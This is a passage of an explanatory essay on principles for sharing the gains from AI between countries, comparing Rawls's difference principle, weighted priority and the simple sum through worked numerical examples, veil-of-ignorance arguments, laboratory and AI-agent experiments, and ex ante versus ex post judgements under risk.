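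We also need a baseline to measure losses, though not to measure levels. The same problem arose when Pogge argued that rich countries actively harm the global poor by imposing unjust economic institutions on them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alan Patten objected that Pogge was comparing the poor with how they would fare under ideal justice. Mathias Risse objected that the usual comparison is with no interaction at all, and by that standard trade may well have helped them. Pogge's recent work compares existing institutions with a reasonable alternative. The farmer has lost nothing compared with the time before AI. But if a reasonable way of sharing the gains would have given him 40 points, he is 28 points short, a larger shortfall than the translator's.

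The same people can be worst-off in both senses. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote a warning from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI and automation could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. A call-centre worker in a poor country who loses her job to a chatbot may end up in a very low position after a very large loss, in which case every rule here except the simple sum gives some reason to put her first. Nobody yet knows how many such workers there will be.

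### One decision or the whole system

To apply any of these rules, we have to specify what it applies to. Suppose that two countries start from the same position and have to make two decisions together. The first is about AI tutors, which Country 1 has the teachers and networks to use well. The second is about AI diagnosis, which Country 2's clinics are well suited to use. Each programme can be divided equally or concentrated in the country where it works best.

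| Decision | Equal division | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors | (2, 2) | (7, 1) |
| Diagnosis | (2, 2) | (1, 6) |
| Total | (4, 4) | (8, 7) |

When the two decisions are judged separately, equal division is better each time under both the plain and the lexical version, because its lowest share is 2 rather than 1. But the two equal divisions give each country a total of 4 points, while the two concentrated programmes give 8 to Country 1 and 7 to Country 2. So although the lexical version satisfies strong Pareto within each decision, applying it to each one separately leaves both countries worse off overall than two programmes that each look unfair.

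Keeping a running total does not solve the problem. After an equal division of the tutors, the countries have 2 each, and the next choice is between (4, 4) and (3, 8). The difference principle requires (4, 4) again. It gives the better result only when applied to all the combinations at once, including (9, 3) and (3, 8), to find the one with the highest minimum. Weighted priority can lead to the same mistake. At e = 2 it favours equal division in each decision taken alone, though at e = 1 it favours the concentrated programmes. Only the simple sum is sure to give the same answer whether the decisions are taken separately or together, because the totals from each decision add up to the overall total.

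What the countries had before also matters. If Country 1 starts at 10 and Country 2 at 50, the best combination for the worst-off is (9, 3), which leaves them with 19 and 53. The benefits alone favour Country 1 by three to one, but it still has far less than Country 2.

Rawls applied the difference principle to the basic structure of society, not to single transactions, and the example supports him. But nobody designs the world economy as a whole, and officials who negotiate an AI agreement usually have no control over migration, debt or most trade rules. They can take people's present positions as given and judge the agreement as a package. They can also negotiate over all the technologies together, since separate talks on tutors and diagnosis would tend to divide each equally.

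A package depends on both halves being carried out. If the tutors go ahead and the diagnostic programme fails, Country 2 gets 1 point instead of the 2 it could have had. Country 2 could sensibly ask for guarantees, or ask for the diagnostic programme to start first, in which case Country 1 would need the guarantees.

We can also rely on the totals only if the parties are countries. Country 2's 7 points might consist of 1 point for pupils in one region and 6 for patients in another. The pupils would then have given up an equal share of the tutors and received nothing in return, although their country gained. If the parties are persons or small groups, we have to work out what each of them gets from both programmes before we can say that the package leaves everyone better off.

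## Which rule would people choose without knowing their own place?

Country 2 can ask for guarantees because it knows that it is Country 2. In Rawls's original position, the people who choose the principles, whom he called the parties, don't have that kind of knowledge. They are behind a "veil of ignorance" and don't know their class, their talents, what they want from life or whether their society is rich or poor. They do know general facts about economics and psychology. Each party wants as many primary goods as possible and doesn't care whether others have more or less. They have to agree unanimously on principles that will bind them once the veil lifts. Rawls thought that whatever they agreed on would be fair, because nobody could shape a principle to suit their own case.

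### Maximin as a rule of choice

Maximin as a rule of distribution is the plain difference principle. Rawls supported it with a rule of choice that is also called maximin, which selects the option whose worst possible result for the chooser is best. For example, someone who has no idea whether it will rain uses the rule of choice if they book a hall for a wedding because rain would ruin an outdoor party, and fairness plays no part in that decision. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance*, keeps the two rules strictly apart and takes his definition of the rule of choice from the statistician Abraham Wald.

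Behind the veil of ignorance, a party who might end up in any of the three groups compares the schemes by how the worst-off group fares in each. This rule selects C, as the difference principle does.

Rawls did not recommend maximin as a rule for everyday decisions. It would stop anyone from crossing a road to collect a prize, because the worst result of crossing is death, and he accepted that following it is irrational when we can estimate the chances. He thought the rule made sense when three conditions all hold: the chooser has no usable probabilities, the rule guarantees a satisfactory minimum and the chooser cares little about getting more, and the other options could lead to results the chooser could hardly accept.

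He argued that the original position comes close to meeting these conditions when the alternative is utilitarianism. Suppose a fourth scheme gives Low 1 point, Middle 60 and High 150, because the other groups live off Low's forced labour. Its total is 211, so a simple sum would rank it above A, B and C. A party who agreed to the simple sum would take a risk of unknown size of ending up in Low, for gains that matter much less than avoiding that result.

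But weighted priority would also reject the fourth scheme, which scores 9.1 even at e = 1, against 10.1 for A. A rule that guarantees a decent minimum and then maximizes the average would reject it too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rawls later said that maximin reasoning alone cannot justify the difference principle, because it fails when the alternative is a "mixed conception" of this kind. Mixed conceptions protect the basic liberties and some form of equal opportunity, guarantee a social minimum and then maximize the average. If the parties could live with the minimum, choosing a mixed conception exposes them to no grave risk, so Rawls's third condition does not hold.

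The choice between B and C raises the same problem. If 13 points are enough for a decent life, 12 probably are too. The worst-case argument then gives a party no reason to turn down the chance of 14 more points in Middle or 48 more in High. In *Minimizing maximin*, Hubin (1980) objected more broadly that Rawls's arguments do not show that maximin reasoning is the only rational approach in the original position.

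Rawls had other arguments against mixed conceptions besides his appeal to reciprocity. He expected that under a mixed conception the poorest would see others prosper without them, or at their expense, and would lose heart and withdraw from public life. Parties who value their self-respect, and who must make an agreement they can keep in good faith, would want to avoid this. He also expected endless disputes about the size of the minimum, with the better-off pressing to reduce it, while the difference principle provides a definite standard.

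The dispute about the size of the minimum is a real drawback, but the prediction about morale depends on how generous the minimum is. That prediction also doesn't favour the difference principle over weighted priority. If being left behind damages people's self-respect, a good index of advantage will count Low as worse off than it is when measured by income alone, and weighted priority will take this into account.

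Some ways of setting the minimum also conflict with strong Pareto. One proposal sets it at a third of the median income. If we treat the index as income, the median under A is Middle's 30, so the minimum is 10 and Low, with 12, is above it. Under B, the median is 45 and the minimum rises to 15, so Low falls below it without having lost anything. A rule that put this minimum first would rank A above B. A fixed minimum avoids this conflict.

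### Harsanyi's equal chance

The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment in the 1950s and reached a different conclusion. He imagined rational, self-interested people choosing between distributions of income without knowing which share they would get, an idea the economist William Vickrey had suggested in 1945. Harsanyi argued that if they have no reason to think any place more likely than another, they should treat all places as equally likely. A party can then expect 37.3 points under A, 59 under B and 38.7 under C, so B is best. Parties who reason this way will always maximize average welfare, which ranks schemes the same way as total welfare if the population is fixed.

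Rawls rejected the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all places as equally likely when there is no reason to think one likelier than another. He assumed that the parties "ignore estimates of likelihoods not supported by particular facts". The veil of ignorance is supposed to hide people's places, so parties who estimated their chances of occupying each one would be guessing at what it hides.

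This answer is weaker than it looks, because parties who gave themselves an equal chance of being anyone would be just as impartial as Rawls's. They couldn't use an equal chance to favour themselves. The odds also strongly affect which rule the parties choose, since the worst case stands out without them, while equal odds make it natural to maximize the average. The original position is therefore a poor test of whether Rawls's or Harsanyi's rule is fairer, because much of the answer depends on how we describe the veil.

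Harsanyi's veil doesn't always lead to the simple sum either. It does if the points measure welfare so that an even chance of 0 or 20 is worth exactly as much as a certain 10. If the points measure income or primary goods, a cautious party may prefer the certain 10. Suppose x points are worth g(x) to such a party, where g is concave. With an equal chance of each place, the value of B is (g(12) + g(45) + g(120)) / 3, which is the weighted-priority formula divided by the number of places. At e = 2, B is worth as much to this party as a certain 26.3 points, compared with 24.4 for C and 22.9 for A. At e = 3, the party would choose C.

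The ranking is the same as under weighted priority, but here g measures how much one person fears a low place, whereas for Parfit it measures how much more a benefit matters when it goes to someone badly off. Rawls later said his argument did not assume the parties were averse to risk, and agreed it would be very weak if it did.

### What ignorance implies about ties

The comparison of A with B doesn't depend on the dispute about probabilities. B is a weak Pareto improvement on A, so it is at least as good in every position and better in two. Decision theorists say that B dominates A. A self-interested party will prefer B, and so has a reason to object to the plain difference principle, which ranks the two equally, and a stronger reason to object to the forbidding reading, which ranks A higher.

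The maximin rule of choice has the same problem as the plain difference principle, because the worst result is 12 under both A and B, so it ranks them equally. A leximin rule of choice would go on to compare the second-worst results, but Gustafsson notes that its verdicts depend on how we divide up the possibilities. Suppose one scheme gives Low 12 and High 70, and another gives Low 30 and High 12. The worst results tie, so the rule selects the first scheme because 70 is more than 30. If we count Low's northern and southern halves as two places, the results from worst to best become 12, 12, 70 and 12, 30, 30, and the rule selects the second scheme, although nobody's position has changed. Dominance avoids this dependence because nobody does worse under B than under A, however finely we divide the groups.

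Dominance supports having some tie-break, but not specifically the lexical one. Neither A nor the scheme that gives the groups 12, 29 and 500 dominates the other, so dominance doesn't settle whether to break that tie in favour of A, as the lexical version does, or by adding up the points. Every rule that satisfies strong Pareto ranks B above A, so the argument supports the lexical version over the plain one, but it supports weighted priority, the simple sum and a fixed floor with a sum above it just as strongly.

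The argument also assumes that the parties don't mind being far behind others. Someone in Low might prefer A because the gap under B is humiliating. But if the humiliation makes Low worse off, the index should reflect it, so Low would have less than 12 under B. Low would then no longer be tied between A and B, and even the plain difference principle would rank A above B.

### Gustafsson's coin toss

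Gustafsson uses similar reasoning against the difference principle itself. If a rule sometimes gives everyone worse prospects than another rule, the parties can see that it is against their interests, whoever they turn out to be. He agrees with Rawls that the parties cannot estimate their chances of being any particular person, but argues that they may use well-founded probabilities of events in society, such as a failed harvest, because principles of justice must cover how risks are shared.

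In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls seems to forbid the parties from reasoning about risks, writing that the veil "excludes all knowledge of likelihoods". Gustafsson takes the remark to be about the parties' actual society. If they could not reason about risks in hypothetical societies either, they could not apply the difference principle as Rawls stated it in 1974, because they could not work out what is to the greatest expected benefit of the least advantaged.

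Ignoring probabilities also has bad results. Suppose one way of organising society has a 99% chance of giving Alice and Bob 101 points each and a 1% chance of giving them 1 each, while another gives Alice 2 and Bob 3 for certain. A rule based only on the worst possible outcome for anyone selects the second. Alice and Bob would give up an option worth an expected 100 points each to avoid a small risk that falls equally on both, and they would end up less equal. Gustafsson says that preferring the second on grounds of justice confuses justice with risk aversion.

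Rawls avoided this result by applying the principle to people's expectations, which economists call judging ex ante. Judging ex post, by the possible final results, also causes trouble. Suppose a safe structure gives Alice and Bob 2 points each, while a risky one gives 5 to one of them and 1 to the other on a fair coin toss. The lowest final result is 2 under the safe structure and 1 under the risky one, so the difference principle, applied ex post, selects the safe one. But each of them can expect 3 points from the risky structure, so the principle selects that one when applied to expectations, as both would want.

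Gustafsson's main case against the ex ante version adds a chance to reconsider. The safe structure now gives Alice and Bob 4 points each. The risky one depends on a coin toss, where heads gives Alice 9 and Bob 1, and tails does the reverse. After the toss, society can switch to the safe structure, but by then it yields only 3 each.

| Plan | Final result | What each can expect at the start |
|---|---|---|
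| Safe structure from the start | 4 each | 4 |
| Risky structure, kept after the toss | 9 for one, 1 for the other | 5 |
| Risky structure, then a switch | 3 each | 3 |

Before the toss, the risky structure offers each of them an expected 5 points, so the ex ante difference principle selects it. After the toss, one of them has 1 point, and the principle requires the switch because switching raises the lower position to 3. They end up with 3 each, although they could have had 4 each by choosing the safe structure at the start. If society foresees the switch, it will choose the safe structure immediately and they will get 4 each. That is still less than the 5 points each could expect under a rule that kept the risky structure however the coin landed.

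We could require society to stick to whichever plan was best for the worst-off at the start. Gustafsson replies that the parties cannot say when the start was, because societies have no exact founding date, generations overlap, and Rawls wanted people to choose the same principles whenever they entered the original position. If the parties count from a time after the toss, they will still require the switch. Saying that a society chooses its basic structure only once doesn't help either, because Gustafsson can leave out the first choice and let the coin land before society chooses anything. The difference principle then gives both people 3, while keeping the unequal result would have given each an expected 5.

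A better reply is that the parties must be able to keep their agreement, and someone left with 1 point by a coin toss may be unable to accept the result. This reply works only if the lowest position is very bad. If we add 100 points to every figure in the table, nobody is poor any more, but the difference principle still requires the switch after the toss, and each person can still expect only 103 or 104 points instead of 105. Gustafsson makes a similar point about caution: his argument doesn't require indifference to risk, only a willingness to accept an even chance of a large gain or a tiny loss.

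The coin toss is also a problem for strong versions of weighted priority. Before the toss, weighted priority ranks the risky structure higher at every value of e, because 5 each is better than 4 each. After it, 9 and 1 are as good as 3 and 3 at e = 1, and at any higher value the rule requires the switch. But if we add 100 points to every figure, weighted priority favours keeping the risky structure even at e = 3. It requires the switch only when the loser would be badly off, which is when the reply about keeping agreements is most convincing. Both versions of the difference principle require the switch however well off the loser is. Gustafsson's argument therefore does not help us choose between the plain and lexical versions, but it supports weighted priority over both.

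### What groups choose in the laboratory

Rawls and Harsanyi each tried to work out alone what other people would agree on. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, blame this method for the disagreement between the two. They argue that one person can't fully imagine the give and take in a group of people with different lives, so researchers should create conditions that encourage impartiality and observe what real groups choose. Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey (1987), in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice*, had already tested two of Rawls's predictions this way: that people would agree unanimously and that they would choose the difference principle.

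Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) describe one of these experiments in detail in *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* because they repeated it with AI agents. In the original, 34 groups of five university students learned about four principles for distributing income. The first maximizes the income of the worst-off, and the second maximizes the average. The other two also maximize the average, but one guarantees a minimum income and the other limits the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

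Each student ranked the principles and then practised with real money. In each of four rounds, students chose a principle, drew one of five income classes at random, and earned a dollar for every $10,000 of income in that class. Then each group discussed the principles for at least five minutes and tried to agree unanimously on one. The chosen principle would determine larger payments, but the students did not know which income distributions it would apply to. If a group failed to agree, a random draw determined its payments.

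Deck and colleagues used 33 groups of agents based on large language models, who took turns to speak and received only symbolic payments.

| Principle chosen | Student groups | AI groups |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average with a guaranteed minimum | 23 | 29 |
| Highest average with a limited gap | 2 | 0 |
| Highest average | 1 | 1 |
| Highest income for the worst-off | 1 | 0 |
| No agreement | 7 | 3 |

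Rawls was largely right that people could agree, since 27 of the 34 student groups did, but only one chose his principle. Harsanyi's prediction was no more accurate. Most groups preferred something like the mixed conceptions that Rawls found hardest to argue against.

The experiment offered both a floor and the difference principle, so it could distinguish support for the two, but it could not distinguish the plain difference principle from the lexical version, since a group that wanted the highest minimum might have supported either. It also offered no weighted option. Students who thought the poor should have extra but limited priority would probably have chosen the floor as the closest match, so some of the 23 groups may have favoured weighted priority.

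We can learn little about people from the agreement among the AI groups, and Deck and colleagues don't treat their agents as substitutes for human participants. The agents' choices also varied with the setup. Fourteen of 33 groups of Chinese models chose the highest income for the worst-off, compared with 4 of 33 groups of American models. Fifteen of 34 groups of Spanish-language agents failed to agree. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data, so some of them could have been repeating a famous result.

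### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues reported five online studies with 2,508 participants, 2,101 of whom remained after exclusions. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of differing density. The other three members were computer bots, though in most of the studies the researchers described them as human. An AI assistant could help some of the members, and the participant chose which of two principles it would follow. One principle told it to collect trees for the players who were most disadvantaged at the start of the round. The other told it to collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants knew which field they had when they chose, and others did not.

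| Study | Main difference | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Real-time game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew that the others were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Labels "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of descriptions | 235 | No clear effect |

The odds ratio compares the odds of choosing to help the worst-off with and without the veil. If half the people who knew their field had chosen to help the worst-off, a ratio of 2.6 would mean that about 72% did so behind the veil. The estimates are rough, especially in the first study, where the plausible range runs from 2.7 to 37.6. The effect seems to depend on the wording, since it was no longer clear when participants saw only charts and neutral labels.

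Weidinger and colleagues also tested whether people would stand by their choice. After the harvest, they gave each participant a new random field and asked which principle they would choose in another round. In the second study, they looked at people who had chosen to help the worst-off but would now gain by switching. Of these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. The veil made no such difference to people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching. Of these, 29% kept their choice if they had chosen behind the veil, and 33% if they had known their field.

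This is encouraging for anyone who hopes governments will agree on a rule early and keep to it. But the second decision was hypothetical, and the maximum harvest bonus was only £1.50. A government that discovers it is hosting the world's most profitable AI firm will have far more to lose by sticking to the rule.

The participants' reasons are also a problem for Rawls's argument. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness explained about 51% of the variation in their choices behind the veil, while their attitudes to risk explained 6.5% and their political views at most 2.5%. Rawls's parties don't care about being fair to one another. They choose fair principles to protect themselves, since they don't know who they are. The participants seem to have cared about fairness already, and the veil made them think about it more. So the study is better evidence that ignorance encourages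 moral reflection than that self-interested people would choose priority for the worst-off.

Weidinger and colleagues call the first principle "prioritarian", though they define it as maximizing the lowest outcome, which is closer to the difference principle. The study could not show whether people supported the plain difference principle, its lexical version, weighted priority or a floor, because it offered only one principle that favoured the worst-off. Supporters of either version of the difference principle would have chosen it, as would people who wanted a floor that the disadvantaged players had not reached or who gave the worst-off enough extra weight. Weidinger and colleagues suggest testing rules that combine a guaranteed return for the worst-off with maximization.

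### What surveys add

*The French and the Italians in relation to the difference principle* (Forse and Tronca, 2018) compared a French survey from 2009 with an Italian one from 2016. Both surveys used representative samples and three scenarios designed to put people behind a veil of ignorance. In both countries, and across many social and ideological divisions, support for maximizing the position of the poorest was much higher than support for strong equality or for the largest total or average wealth.

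These results don't necessarily contradict those from the student groups, because the options were different. Most student groups chose a guaranteed minimum when it was offered, while most people here favoured the poorest when the main alternatives were strong equality and the highest total or average. This comparison doesn't tell us how many people would have preferred a guaranteed minimum and, like the harvesting studies, it can't show which form of priority people prefer. Someone who most wanted a guaranteed minimum or weighted priority could easily have made both choices.

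Survey respondents were much less sure whether a society is more just when its poorest members are more numerous but richer, or fewer but poorer. Both versions of the difference principle favor the first society, because its poorest members have more. Under weighted priority, the answer depends on how many people are poor and how far below the others they are. The respondents' hesitation therefore counts against absolute priority, but only slightly, because the question was abstract and may have confused them.

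We would learn more from a few concrete choices. A researcher could show people pairs of schemes without telling them which group they will join. The table shows how four rules rank the two schemes in each pair.

| Choice | Plain | Lexical | Weighted, e = 2 | Floor of 12, then a simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 30, 70 or 12, 29, 500 | Tie | First | Second | Second |
| 12, 45, 120 or 13, 31, 72 | Second | Second | First | First |
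| 12, 45, 120 or 12, 65, 100 | Tie | Second | Second | Tie |

No two columns are the same, so a consistent set of answers would show which of the four rules a person was following. The simple sum gives the same answers as the floor on all three questions. To separate them, the researcher could also ask people to choose between (12, 45, 120) and (1, 60, 150). The sum favors the second option, while the other rules favor the first.

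None of the studies described here asked questions like these. Researchers who want to apply the answers to AI benefits should ask people in countries that expect to be in Low as well as those in High. At least four of the five harvesting studies recruited only UK residents.

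## How do the rules rank policies whose winners and losers are unknown?

People behind the veil of ignorance know what each scheme gives to every position, but not which position is theirs. A finance minister, by contrast, knows which country she represents, but not whether AI will make it rich. Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, call this "resource uncertainty", meaning uncertainty about how much a society will have to distribute and who will get it. They complain that Rawls and his critics in the 1970s argued only about the imagined uncertainty of the original position and overlooked resource uncertainty.

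Under ordinary uncertainty, people usually have some idea of their chances. A country with large data centres and several leading AI firms is more likely to gain from AI than a country with neither. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models whether states would agree to pause work on superintelligence, and each state in the model knows whether it is the frontrunner or the laggard. A rule for sharing the gains therefore needs a way to handle probabilities.

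### Expected positions and final positions

Suppose two countries can choose between two AI policies. Under policy P, one of them will become home to the leading AI industry, with an even chance for each. Policy Q develops AI more slowly and spreads it evenly. The pairs give the positions of Country 1 and Country 2.

| Policy | If Country 1 leads | If Country 2 leads | What each country can expect |
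|---|---|---|---|
| P | (20, 10) | (10, 20) | 15 |
| Q | (14, 14) | (14, 14) | 14 |

To apply the difference principle ex ante, we average each country's possible results and rank the policies by the lowest average, so P wins by 15 to 14. To apply it ex post, we find the lowest position in each outcome and rank the policies by the average of those positions. Whoever ends up worse off under P has 10, so Q wins by 14 to 10.

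In symbols, let p_s be the probability of outcome s, and x_is the position of party i in that outcome.

- Ex ante score: the minimum over i of Σ_s p_s x_is
- Ex post score: Σ_s p_s × (the minimum over i of x_is)

The ex post score is never higher than the ex ante score, because in each outcome the lowest position is at or below that of any particular country. The two scores are equal if the same country is worst off in every outcome.

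*Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) applies this choice to placing a shared facility, where a planner can minimise either the largest expected cost to anyone or the expected value of the largest cost. The two standards can give very different results. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) describes an allocation that is envy-free judged by expected values but has only a 0.0099 probability of being envy-free once the results are known. Another allocation is not envy-free by expected values but has a 0.99 probability of being envy-free afterwards.

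The same paper proves that the order makes no difference to a simple sum, because the average of a total equals the sum of the averages. So P scores 30 and Q scores 28 either way. The order matters only for rules that depend on how the total is distributed.

| Rule | Judged ex ante | Judged ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference principle | P | Q |
| Lexical difference principle | P | Q |
| Weighted priority | P | P if e is below about 1.2, otherwise Q |
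| Simple sum | P | P |

The table's ex post lexical rule comes from Fleurbaey (2009), *Assessing risky social situations*. It compares policies by the expected value of the lowest position, then of the second lowest, and so on. These values are 10 and 20 for P, and 14 and 14 for Q. The plain and lexical versions agree here, so the choice between P and Q depends on whether we judge by prospects or by results.

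### Objections to judging by prospects

Fleurbaey objects that a policy can look harmless ex ante even when we already know it will turn out badly. He imagines that climate change will either benefit the far north and south and harm the tropics, or do the reverse. Either way, the distribution ends up much worse than it is now, but nobody's expected position falls, because everyone might be among the winners. A rule based only on expectations would therefore not count this change as bad.

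Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) develop the point in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!* with a case that has the same structure as P and Q. Two children, Adam and Bill, will go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, gives them one of two medicines. The first leaves both with considerably impaired vision, valued at 0.8. The second preserves one child's excellent sight, valued at 1, and leaves the other child severely impaired, at 0.65, with each child equally likely to get the better outcome. The second medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each child, so a guardian who cared only about one child would choose it.

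Teresa cares about the worse-off, and she can work out that she would choose the equal medicine if she knew which child would lose, whichever child it was. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that it is therefore irrational for her to choose differently merely because she lacks that information. An official who prefers (14, 14) to both (20, 10) and (10, 20) should choose Q for the same reason. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that the argument gives no guidance if only one child is involved, or if both children's fates always go together, because full information would then sometimes favour one medicine and sometimes the other.

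Expectations also depend on how we identify a party. P gives Country 1 an expected 15, but it gives "the country that will host the leading firm" 20 and "the country that will not" 10. These descriptions pick out the same two countries. *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the principle of choosing whatever improves everyone's prospects is not completely defined. It favours requiring a policy to be better on every way of completing the definition. P fails that test if the descriptions above count as ways of identifying the parties.

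People who judge by prospects can reply that having a chance is worth something. If one country must end up at 10, it seems less unfair if that country could have been the winner. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) points out that societies already accept some policies that treat people equally only in advance. In a randomised medical trial, for example, patients have the same chance of getting a new drug, but only some get it. However, doctors may run such a trial only if they do not know beforehand which treatment is better, and the results help later patients. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a fair chance might make the riskier medicine the better choice if priority to the worst-off is weak. The reply is much weaker for AI, because the countries likely to end up at the bottom never had an equal chance of winning.

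### Objections to judging by results

The most serious complaint against ex post rules is that they override what everyone would accept in advance. Both governments expect 15 from P and 14 from Q, so if they care only about their expected positions, both will vote for P. A rule that selects Q implies that both are wrong about their own interests.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that this agreement rests on ignorance, because one of the two governments would change its vote if it knew the result. They also argue that Teresa does not have to defer to Adam and Bill, even if they are adults, because the medicine is hers and neither has a right to decide what she does with it. But they concede that an agent whom both people have appointed to pursue their expected interests may well have good reason to choose what both prefer. Governments that negotiate over AI are much more like appointed agents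 than like Teresa. If two well-informed governments choose P with their own resources, neither can easily complain afterwards about the result, but the worst-off villagers in the losing country still can if nobody consulted them.

Weighted priority faces another objection. Suppose a new policy has an even chance of giving both countries 20 or both countries 10. Neither country can fall behind the other, and each expects 15. The difference principle prefers this policy to a certain 14 on either way of judging. But if we apply weighted priority to the final results at e = 2, the policy is worth only as much as a certain 13.3, so the rule prefers the 14. Fleurbaey asks how a concern about inequality could justify this caution when no inequality can arise.

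He solves this by converting each outcome into its "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then averaging those levels. The shared gamble now scores 15 and beats the certain 14. At e = 2, the outcome (20, 10) is as good as 13.3 for both countries, so Q still beats P. The method keeps the concern for inequality without the unwanted caution about shared gambles.

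But it violates separability, so the ranking can depend on people whom a policy does not affect. The ex post difference principle has the same fault. Suppose only Country 1 faces a choice, between a certain 14 points and an even chance of 20 or 10, while Country 2's points do not change. If Country 2 has 50, Country 1 is always the worse-off, and the gamble ranks higher, averaging 15 against 14. If Country 2 has 14, the gamble's lowest position is 14 in the good outcome and 10 in the bad one, which averages 12, so the certain option ranks higher. If Country 2 has 5, it is always the worse-off, so the plain version ranks the two options equally, and the lexical version ranks the gamble higher because the second position averages 15 instead of 14.

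It is hard to see why the right decision for Country 1 should depend on a neighbour that the decision does not affect. Fleurbaey mentions an even stranger case, in which the unaffected people are dead. Their well-being can no longer change, but it could still alter how we rank risks for the living. If we leave past generations out, the ranking may depend on when we make it.

### Mongin and Pivato's compromise

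Mongin and Pivato accept that both ways of judging have merit, and also want to soften maximin. Their example is a choice between laissez-faire and social insurance. Person 1 may have bad luck, such as illness or job loss, and Person 2 faces no risk.

| Policy | Person 1 with bad luck | Person 1 without it | Person 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | −1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Insurance | 1 | 3 | 2 |

If the chance of bad luck is 30%, Person 1 and Person 2 can each expect 2.5 under laissez-faire. Under insurance, Person 2 has the lower expectation, 2, so the ex ante rule favours laissez-faire. The ex post rule favours insurance, because the lowest position averages 1.7 under insurance and 1.45 under laissez-faire. Both rules favour laissez-faire when the chance of bad luck is below 20%, and insurance when it is above 40%.

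To make the rules less extreme, Mongin and Pivato borrow "min-of-means", a formula that the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler developed for individual choices. We choose a range of acceptable weights for the parties instead of one fixed set. For example, each of two people might have a weight anywhere from one third to two thirds, as long as the weights add up to 1. The score is the lowest weighted average of their positions that any acceptable set of weights produces. The lowest average always gives the worse-off person as much weight as the range allows, so the outcome (20, 10) scores two thirds of 10 plus one third of 20, or 13.3.

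If every set of weights is acceptable, the lowest average puts all the weight on the worst-off, so the rule becomes maximin. If only equal weights are acceptable, the score is the ordinary average. Mongin and Pivato prove that widening the range always makes the rule at least as egalitarian. With the range from one third to two thirds, laissez-faire does better than before, winning ex post up to a 36% chance of bad luck and ex ante up to 44%. The paper gives these thresholds as 1/3 and 7/12, but those values do not follow from the example's numbers.

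A min-of-means rule also meets strong Pareto without a tie-break, provided that every acceptable set gives each party some weight. In the example with three schemes for Low, Middle and High, if each group must have at least 1% of the weight, the ranking is C, then B, then A, exactly as under the lexical difference principle. If the minimum is 2%, B moves to the top. The rule is also continuous, and its ranking stays the same if we add an equal amount to everyone's position, which solves the problem that weighted priority had with the zero point of an index. Mongin and Pivato admit that this last feature has a drawback. A ten-point gap may matter much less once everyone has gained 100 points, but the rule treats it as equally important.

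We still have to decide whether to apply the formula before averaging over outcomes (ex post) or after (ex ante). Mongin and Pivato show that a rule that judges each party's prospects separately by one standard, and each outcome's distribution separately by one standard, can only be a sum with fixed weights. Such a sum gives no special weight to whoever turns out to be worst off, so a rule that favors the worst-off cannot fully satisfy both approaches. Mongin and Pivato also prove that, by one measure, the ex post version is at least as egalitarian as the ex ante version. They do not think this settles the matter, and they point to an example that they trace to *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* by Gilboa, Ben-Porath and Schmeidler. In the example, two outcomes are equally likely, and the scores use the plain difference principle.

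| Policy | First outcome | Second outcome | Ex ante | Ex post | Average of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Even chances | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fixed winner | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It seems natural to rank the policies in the order of the table, because the shared fate is equal at every stage, the even chances are equal only at the start, and the fixed winner is never equal. The ex ante rule alone ranks the first two policies equally, and the ex post rule alone ranks the last two equally. A mixture of the two rules separates all three, so Mongin and Pivato recommend a mixture, but they leave open how much weight each rule should get.

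With half the weight on each part, P scores 12.5 and loses to Q's 14. P wins only if the ex ante part gets more than 80% of the weight. Fleurbaey objects that mixing two such rules adds up their drawbacks. He is right that a mixture can choose P even when an official who knew the result would always choose Q, and that with other weights it can still overrule both governments. But anyone who thinks chances and results both matter has to balance them, and a mixture makes the weights explicit.

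### Agreeing to share before the winner is known

The countries can avoid the dispute over P and Q by choosing P and agreeing beforehand to split the total equally. Whoever wins, the result is then (15, 15), which beats Q by 15 to 14 on both expected and final positions. Each country does better than under Q in every outcome, so weighted priority and the simple sum also favour this arrangement, however we treat the risk.

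The countries have to agree before the result is known, because afterwards the winner has 20 points and gains nothing by handing over 5. Beforehand, both face the same gamble, so either will prefer a certain 15 if it values each extra point a little less than the one before. Similarly, in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible widens the range of cases in which both sides would rationally pause development, as does a smaller advantage for the winner.

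Agreement on sharing is easy when the odds are even. If Country 1 has a 70% chance of winning, it can expect 17 points under P without sharing, and Country 2 can expect 13. An equal split would cost Country 1 two expected points. It might still agree if it dislikes risk, but with risk aversion of e = 2 it would refuse, because it would accept 15 only if its chance of winning were at most two in three. Country 1 would accept a guaranteed 17 for itself and 13 for Country 2, but Country 2 would get 14 under Q. Self-interested bargaining therefore tends to give each country a share that reflects its odds, so giving priority to the worst-off requires more than self-interest.

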